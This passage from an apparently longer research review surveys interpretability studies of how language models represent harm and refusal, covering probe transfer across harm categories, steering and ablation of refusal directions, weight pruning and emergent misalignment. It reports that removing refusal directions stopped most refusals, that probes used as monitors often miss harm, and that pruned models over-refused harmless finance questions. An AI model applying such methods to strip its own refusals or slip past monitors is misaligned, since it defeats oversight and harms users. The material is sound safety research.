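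Fine-tuning also affected the two signals differently. After training on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer harmful requests outside the training data, but their harm scores at the last token of the request hardly changed. This supports the idea from the safety fine-tuning experiments that training can change how a model responds to harmful requests without changing which requests it recognises as harmful. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two signals can be separate, but allow that models may also encode harm and refusal in more entangled ways.

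### How far categories differ

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm direction and a refusal direction for each CatQA category. In Qwen2, the harm direction for the hate, harassment and violence category had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for its refusal direction. Sharing one set of harmless prompts across categories would inflate both figures, so it doesn't easily explain the gap.

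If this pattern is general, refusal training on a few categories should spread more widely than a harm detector trained on the same categories. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that, in emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning can affect many domains because it acts on a refusal representation they share. The same mechanism could explain why Del Pinal and colleagues' harassment-only training reduced harmful answers about chemical weapons.

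The categories were further apart in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in the older Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models have a finer understanding of harm, but the models also differ in many other ways, including their safety training. In Olmo, Maruyama and Pace found that the first stage of chat training moved privacy and hate speech closer to a general harm direction. Llama 2's similar directions might therefore come from how its developers trained it to behave rather than from a weaker ability to tell harms apart.

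Olmo's harm categories shared a common component, but some were closer to each other than others. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight group throughout training. Privacy was the furthest from the rest, with hate speech and discrimination in between. This looks like a mixture of the toy models, with no category isolated.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured refusal directions for 11 kinds of request, some harmful and others unanswerable because they lacked information or assumed that the model had a body. The directions came from a chat-template token where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is encoded, so they do not measure harm recognition. The table gives some of the cosines for Gemma-2-9B. Its columns are four categories from SorryBench, a benchmark of requests that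 models should refuse.

| Direction | Hate speech | Help with crimes | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with crimes | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Unsafe requests (CoCoNot) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Unsafe requests (WildGuardMix) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
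| Requests with missing information (CoCoNot) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories' directions. When Joad and colleagues repeatedly estimated a category's direction from samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, the estimates had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with one another. Overlap between samples may have raised the cosines for categories with small pools, since any two samples of 32 from the 47 hate speech prompts must share at least 17. But the category for help with crimes had a pool of 128 prompts, and its estimates also had an average cosine of 0.99.

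The harmless prompts are again a likely source of bias. Joad and colleagues used harmless prompts from WildGuardMix for nearly all the directions, including those for SorryBench and CoCoNot. The WildGuardMix direction compares prompts from one source, so differences between sources largely cancel out, but the SorryBench and CoCoNot directions also contain whatever distinguishes those benchmarks from WildGuardMix. That would help explain why the direction for requests with missing information, which aren't harmful, has cosines of about 0.4 with the SorryBench categories and only 0.13 with WildGuardMix's unsafe requests. It would also help explain why SorryBench's hate speech direction is closer to its unqualified advice direction than to the direction for WildGuardMix's general collection of unsafe prompts.

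### Different directions, similar refusals

Joad and colleagues steered three models along each of the 11 directions. At the strength they used for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act as a single control for refusal and differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce. For example, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model explain that it was an AI without feelings.

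At such high strengths, though, there is little room for the directions to differ. At less than a third of that strength, each direction still made the model refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but the refusal rate on harmless requests ranged from 38% for the missing-information direction to 82% for the unqualified-advice direction. The directions have broadly similar effects, but some induce refusal much more strongly than others.

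Removing a direction gave a different result. On Gemma, removing any one category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals, while removing the best direction from a mixture of sources stopped 81%. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence that single-category directions transfer poorly and that refusal has a shared core. But removing the unqualified-advice direction stopped none of the 227 refusals in the test, which included refusals of requests for such advice. Because that direction failed on its own category, its failure on other categories is weak evidence about transfer.

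How the researchers chose the prompts seems to have mattered at least as much as the harm category. Two directions computed from differently selected WildGuardMix prompts stopped 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals. The best of five runs with short questions that the model had refused bluntly reached 81%. Taking a few prompts from each of the 11 categories gave 46% on average.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see how directions at wide angles could have similar effects. These networks are trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that fired more often on refused requests than on answered harmless ones. Any two lists shared at least 73% of their features. Two directions can therefore combine many of the same features in different proportions, although the shared harmless prompts probably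 increase the overlap.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, also argue against a single refusal direction. They find several independent directions that form a "concept cone", the set of all mixtures of some basic directions with no negative weights. Two directions near opposite edges of a wide cone can have a low cosine similarity and still both produce refusal. A low cosine similarity between the refusal directions for fraud and self-harm would therefore not show that the model needs separate training to refuse each.

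### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

The clearest evidence of unrelated directions comes from *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), which compared harmful content with unsafe tool use in AI agents. In unsafe tool use, an action is unsafe only because of its context. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice might pay it without writing anything harmful.

The transcripts came in matched pairs. In each tool-use pair, the messages and the final action were identical, but one version left out information from the description of the tool the agent called. In each harmful-content pair, the scenario and tools were the same, but only one transcript contained harmful content. Because every unsafe transcript had its own safe partner, the harm directions were not computed against a shared harmless set, which could have made them look alike.

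The cosine between the two risk directions was close to zero in most layers of the two general-purpose models. Directions for the same risk, estimated from separate halves of its pairs, had cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so noise can't explain the near-zero cosine between risks. In three guard models, each direction also ranked pairs for its own risk better than pairs for the other risk.

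A single linear probe can still use both directions by weighting each. If two perpendicular directions have equal length, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each one. In the toy model, a probe along that sum would score 0.93 on both risks, while a probe dedicated to one risk would score 0.98 on that risk. Jiao and Anderson trained a single linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-4B, using six collections of agent transcripts. Its average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts) was 80.7%. When they left each collection out of training in turn, the average fell to 62.6%. On TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, macro-F1 fell from 77.5% to 41.7%.

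That drop may have occurred because the other collections contain too few examples of TraceSafe's kind of risk, but differences in format and labelling rules could also explain it. It is unclear how much the result applies to harm topics. Deciding whether a user authorised a payment is a different kind of judgement from recognising hate speech, so the directions for those two may well be further apart than the directions for fraud and harassment.

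### What a cosine predicts about transfer

Under the cosine rule from the toy model, the cosine between two category directions is the fraction of the test category's own z-score that a transferred probe keeps. If the test category's own probe has an AUROC of 0.98, the rule makes these predictions:

| Cosine | Angle | AUROC of the transferred probe | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
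|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.73 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.89 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.97 | 67% |

With a cosine of 0.3, the probe would be nearly useless as a monitor, although 0.3 is about 20 times the typical cosine between random directions. With a cosine of 0.8, it would have an excellent AUROC but still miss half of the harmful prompts at a strict threshold.

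These predictions apply only if the test uses the same kind of harmless prompts as the cosine measurement. Suppose that 10% of each direction's squared length is shared harm, 20% is specific to the category and 70% reflects the difference between the harmful prompts' source and Alpaca. The cosine between two categories' directions is then 0.8. If a researcher tests the probe on harmful and harmless prompts from the same source, the 70% disappears from the test category's direction, and the cosine between the probe and the remaining direction is only 0.18. If a probe trained on the matched prompts scored 0.98, the transferred probe would score about 0.65.

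The angles also did not predict transfer in Zhao and colleagues' own detector, which flagged a prompt if its average $s(h)$ across layers was positive. They tested it on unsafe text from OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose categories and sources differed from those of the detector's examples. It caught 80% to 94% of the unsafe text in each category on Llama 2, but only 20% to 51% on Qwen2. They suggest that Llama 2 generalised better because its category directions are closer together.

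The ToxicChat results suggest a simpler explanation, that the Llama 2 detector flags more prompts, safe and unsafe alike. It caught 73% of unsafe prompts but passed only 35% of safe ones, while the Qwen2 detector caught 34% and passed 80%. The two rates average 54% for Llama 2 and 57% for Qwen2. The moderation results count only unsafe text, so they would not show false alarms on safe text.

Adding a few harmful examples from the moderation dataset raised the Qwen2 detector's catch rates to between 83% and 95%. Zhao and colleagues mention 50 examples of sexual content as an illustration of what they added. If those were the only additions, sexual content raised detection of self-harm from 51% to 92%, and the new examples probably helped more by matching the dataset's style than by covering the topic. The detector may also have flagged more safe text.

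An average cosine can also hide large differences between pairs of categories. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2 harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and again asked whether each could cause harm, while steering the model against the harm directions of various categories. The model answered "No" every time when steered against the requests' own category direction or the adult-content direction, but only 32% of the time with the political-campaigning direction and 52% with the average direction across all categories. If every category had the same shared part and unrelated residuals, averaging would cancel the residuals, so the average direction should work better than that of any single other category. The adult-content result fits better with some harm categories having especially similar directions, which the average cosine of 0.6 doesn't show.

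## Interventions on shared and category-specific harm components

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts shows that a model's activations contain information that distinguishes them, but not that the model uses it. In the toy model, the source direction $u$ separated the two groups as well as real harm did, but a model's responses could be entirely independent of $u$. Researchers test whether a model uses a component by changing it, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Adding a component tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

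Results can be misleading because an added vector may be larger than those that occur in ordinary use, and removing part of a model may damage it in general. A good experiment therefore also makes random changes of the same size for comparison.

### Subtracting the shared direction

Park and colleagues started from matched pairs like the one about cannabis and tomatoes. They used 100 pairs for each of the 11 CatQA categories, 20 from each subcategory, and another 100 pairs drawn about evenly from all the categories. For each set, they computed the difference-in-means direction at every layer. The category sets gave the directions $v_c$, and the pooled set gave the shared direction $g$. The category residual is

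$$r_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot g)\,g.$$

The number in brackets measures how far $v_c$ extends along $g$.

The subtraction removes only one direction, so anything that only a few categories share can remain in the residual. Suppose the categories form two equal families with orthogonal unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The pooled direction then points along $f_1 + f_2$, and subtracting it from a category in the first family leaves $(f_1 - f_2)/2$. This residual looks category-specific but still contains half of the first family's harm signal.

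### Steering with the residuals

The researchers added each residual to the activations of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They asked each model Zhao and colleagues' question about possible harm and counted how often the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". In a second test, they counted how often the models began to refuse.

They scaled every residual to a fixed fraction of the shared direction's length. The fraction was 0.25 for Gemma and Llama and 0.6 for Qwen, because Qwen hardly changed at 0.25. The test therefore measures each residual's effect at a standard strength, not how much of the category's own direction the residual makes up.

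The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on harm judgements in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect, even though the researchers added vectors of the same length. These five serve as a control, showing that adding a vector of this length doesn't by itself make a prompt look harmful.

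The models largely agreed on the order of the categories, as rank correlations show (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

| Models compared | Effect on harm judgements | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

With only 11 categories, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, so the agreement between Llama and Qwen on refusals could be due to chance. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but only the fifth most in Llama.

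In Qwen, a residual can greatly increase harm judgements while causing few refusals. The hate residual raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time. The illegal-activity residual raised that share by only 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed refusals phrased differently.

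Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals encode harmfulness beyond the subject matter of their category, while others mostly encode the subject. The two are hard to tell apart for the two strongest categories. One adult-content pair contrasts a request for a pornographic screenplay with a request for a romantic drama, so the prompts differ in sexual explicitness, which also defines the category. Adding that difference to a harmless request may just make the request look pornographic, which the model has learned to classify as harmful.

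The two strongest residuals may also share a component. Zhao and colleagues found that steering against the adult-content direction changed Qwen2's judgement of hateful requests as much as steering against the hate direction did. If models have a common component for offensive content, as opposed to dangerous instructions, subtracting one pooled direction would leave much of it in both residuals. The cosine between the two residuals would help test this.

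A residual with a weak steering effect can still be useful to a monitor, because a probe can read a direction that the model doesn't use. The fraud residual, for example, might separate fraudulent requests from honest ones very well even if the model doesn't use it when asked about harm.

### Separate signals that merge in later layers

In a third experiment, Park and colleagues added a residual at a single layer, at the last token of a harmless request, and measured the cosine between the activation and the shared direction at every later layer. Although the residual was orthogonal to the shared direction at the layer where they added it, most residuals raised the cosine in later layers more than random directions did. The effect grew with the strength of the intervention and was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers.

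A small example shows how this could happen. Take $r_c$ to have length 1, and suppose that an activation consists only of the residual, $x = 2r_c$, so its cosine with $g$ is 0. If the next layer responds to $r_c$ by writing along $g$, the activation might become

$$x' = x + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_c \cdot x)\,g = 2r_c + g.$$

Its cosine with $g$ is now $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. The later layer has turned a category-specific signal into a shared one.

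However, a layer that leaves the activation unchanged could produce the same number, because the researchers recomputed the shared direction at each layer and it may differ between layers. If the shared direction at the next layer is $g + \tfrac{1}{2}r_c$, the unchanged activation $2r_c$ also has a cosine of 0.45 with it. Comparisons with random directions cannot distinguish the two explanations, because random directions have no particular relation to either version of the shared direction.

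The pattern across categories favours the first explanation. The pooled direction is roughly the average of the 11 category directions, so the residuals, at their original lengths, add up to about zero. A later shared direction that leans towards some of them must therefore lean away from others. A lean alone can't easily explain increases for most categories, unless a few long residuals balance many short ones.

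If later layers do convert residuals into the shared harm direction, then whether the model represents harm with one direction or many depends on the layer. A model could recognise hate speech and privacy violations through separate components in its middle layers, then combine them into a common signal in later layers. Probes on later layers should then transfer better between categories, which could be tested by computing a transfer matrix for each layer. Deleting the shared direction at one layer would also not remove it permanently, since later layers could rebuild it from the residuals.

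The results held on a second set of 100 instructions, but the evidence comes from three models of similar size, one taxonomy and one token position.

### Two triggers for refusal

Refusals may work similarly, with separate triggers leading to one response. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for this structure in Gemma-2-9B. They compared requests for harmful content with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your exact system prompt?" (the system prompt is the developer's instructions to the model). Gemma refused or deflected both. Linear classifiers that separated each group from ordinary questions gave two directions about 75 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.25).

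The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to switch off the 250 features most associated with harmful content. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100%. Switching off the features associated with self-reference instead reduced refusals of questions about the model from 100% to 35%, and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

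The second half of this result is weaker than it looks because the refusal rates come from phrase matching. When a language model classified the same answers, outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% after the change, deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and 10% of the later answers were neither. Most of the lost refusals had become deflections, so the model still declined in 90% of its answers.

Their main experiment also measured wording. They added the harmful-content direction to questions about the model, and Gemma's use of vocabulary about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The vocabulary list includes phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals. Gemma still refused over 80% of the time, but it now said that revealing its instructions could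 harm people. The reverse experiment, which pushed harmful requests towards self-reference, had a much smaller effect, from 0.21 to 2.75 matches per 100 tokens.

This supports Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal directions for different kinds of request differ mainly in style. But the experiment used only 10 prompts of each kind to fit the directions and 10 to 20 to test them. Self-reference also isn't a harm category, so the 75-degree angle is weak evidence of how far apart the triggers for fraud and self-harm might be.

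### Removing the weights that write harmful answers

The strongest evidence for a shared component comes from pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers and pruned them. They bypassed the models' refusals in order to collect harmful answers and measure the effect of pruning.

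For each weight $W$, they computed

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request}).$$

The loss $L$ is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by approximately $-I(W)$, so the weights with the most negative scores contribute most to producing harmful answers. The researchers ranked the weights by this score, averaged over harmful answers to AdvBench requests. They then made a second list of weights that mattered for ordinary Alpaca instructions and left any weight on both lists unchanged.

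The weights that remained made up about 0.0005% of each model, or about 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Pruning them greatly reduced harmful answers, while pruning random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. When the researchers instead pruned weights for factual knowledge, trivia scores and harmful answers declined roughly together.

To test whether the harmful weights were specific to a category, the researchers selected weights using one category, excluding all examples of a second, then pruned them and measured harmful answers in the second. They did this for adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations in three models. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. For instance, weights selected with malware requests were also important for writing hate speech.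 The sets of weights for different harms overlapped far more with one another than with the set for trivia questions.

One possible objection is shared style, since all the selection requests came from AdvBench and the answers came from the same models. The test requests came from a different benchmark, HEx-PHI, which weakens the objection, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the source. On AdvBench requests held out for validation, pruning could cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-answer score by 97% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 points. On HEx-PHI, with the same thorough bypass of refusals, the score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The two measurements used different rules for choosing how many weights to prune, so the source may not explain the whole gap, but this looks like partial transfer.

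The pruned weights may also relate to subjects the model has learned to refuse, rather than to harm itself. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but it apologised first in 73% of cases. Companies train models to be careful about financial advice, so these questions are close to the kind a model refuses.

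The weights are few but spread across layers. In the two Qwen models, no block of consecutive layers up to half the model's depth contained enough of them to reproduce the full effect.

### Models with and without safety training

The shared component is much clearer in models with safety training. Orgad and colleagues measured how much pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than 5 percentage points. The last column gives the result for chat models when the researchers bypassed refusals more thoroughly.

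| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model, more thorough bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.3% | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 37.1% | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The chat version of Mistral had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Its figure falls from 65.5% to 12.2% in the last column, so pruning mostly made the model refuse more and did not remove its ability to write harmful answers.

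Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates the ability to produce harm in a compact set of weights. The Qwen models complicate this claim because their base versions already show nearly the full effect. The researchers point out that these base models also refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that their original training text contained examples of safe behaviour. That is plausible, but it leaves the other three families as the main evidence for a difference between base and chat models.

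Olmo can be studied in more detail because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. After training on example answers, the reduction was 82.4%, but it fell to 38.5% with the more thorough bypass. After the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, the figures were 98.0% and 83.1%. So the model learned to refuse before it developed a separable set of weights for producing harm. Several things change between training stages, so it's uncertain which of them was responsible.

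If safety training creates the shared component, transfer between categories may reflect how developers trained a model more than it reflects harm itself. A monitor or a fine-tune could transfer more or less on a base model than on a chat model.

### Emergent misalignment

A compact set of weights for producing harm could explain emergent misalignment. If training on bad medical advice strengthens weights used for every kind of harmful answer, the model should also become more harmful on other subjects. Orgad and colleagues tested this with three sets of training data, on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. Each set had 6,000 examples, 5,000 for fine-tuning and 1,000 for finding the weights to prune. They pruned the original model before fine-tuning it. A response counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the training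 subject.

Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment when the pruning and fine-tuning data covered the same subject, and in most cases it worked about as well when they covered different subjects. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the training subject as readily as unpruned ones, so pruning limited how far the behaviour spread beyond that subject. However, pruning weights selected with harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. Obeying a malicious user and giving malicious advice to an innocent one therefore seem to depend on partly different weights, though each seems to rely on fairly similar weights across subjects.

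Emergent misalignment also varies with the subject of the fine-tuning data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six subjects and asked each model whether it resembled a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on financial, medical and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet all six gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept only the worst of ten answers to each question, 87% to 93% of those were harmful in the first group and 65% to 97% in the second.

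This complicates the persona account that Del Pinal and colleagues favour for safety fine-tuning. If narrow training simply brought out a malicious character, all six models should describe themselves as malicious. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. Classifiers for each also worked well across models, although some transfer is expected between models that share a starting point.

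### Producing harm and detecting it

The pruning results are about writing harmful answers, whereas a monitor has to recognise harm. Orgad and colleagues asked pruned models to judge whether requests were harmful and explain why, to check whether pruning had also damaged their ability to recognise harm. The pruned models refused nearly all requests for explanations, and Qwen refused most requests for a judgement, so the researchers bypassed refusals here as well.

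| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer score (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

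The researchers conclude that recognition survives almost intact. That holds for harmful requests, but Llama's false alarms rose from 2% to 32%, which would be a serious problem for a monitor. The loss is still small compared with the collapse in harmful answers. The sets of weights for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm also overlapped little, with any two sharing less than 3.3% of the weights in either.

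A shared mechanism for producing harm does not imply a shared signal for detecting it. A model could recognise fraud and self-harm through unrelated components and still use the same weights to write harmful answers about both. A probe trained on fraud would then fail on self-harm, while pruning the weights used to write harmful answers about fraud would also suppress those about self-harm. This would be another reason, besides a shared refusal signal, for safety fine-tunes to transfer more widely than probes.

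The attempts to prune harm detection are hard to interpret. In Llama, pruning removed detection only when it also damaged trivia accuracy and coherence, so detection seems to depend on the model's general grasp of language. In Qwen, removing certain weights made the model answer "no" to almost every request, harmful or harmless, but its explanations of harm remained good. The model may have lost its tendency to answer "yes" rather than its ability to recognise harm.

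A more direct test would apply their cross-category design to detection. Researchers would prune the weights that matter for recognising malware requests, then measure recognition of hate speech and self-harm. A decline in every category would be good evidence of a common detection signal. To rule out a change in how the model answers as the cause, they would also need to fit new probes to the pruned model's activations and check whether those probes still separated harmful requests from matched harmless ones.
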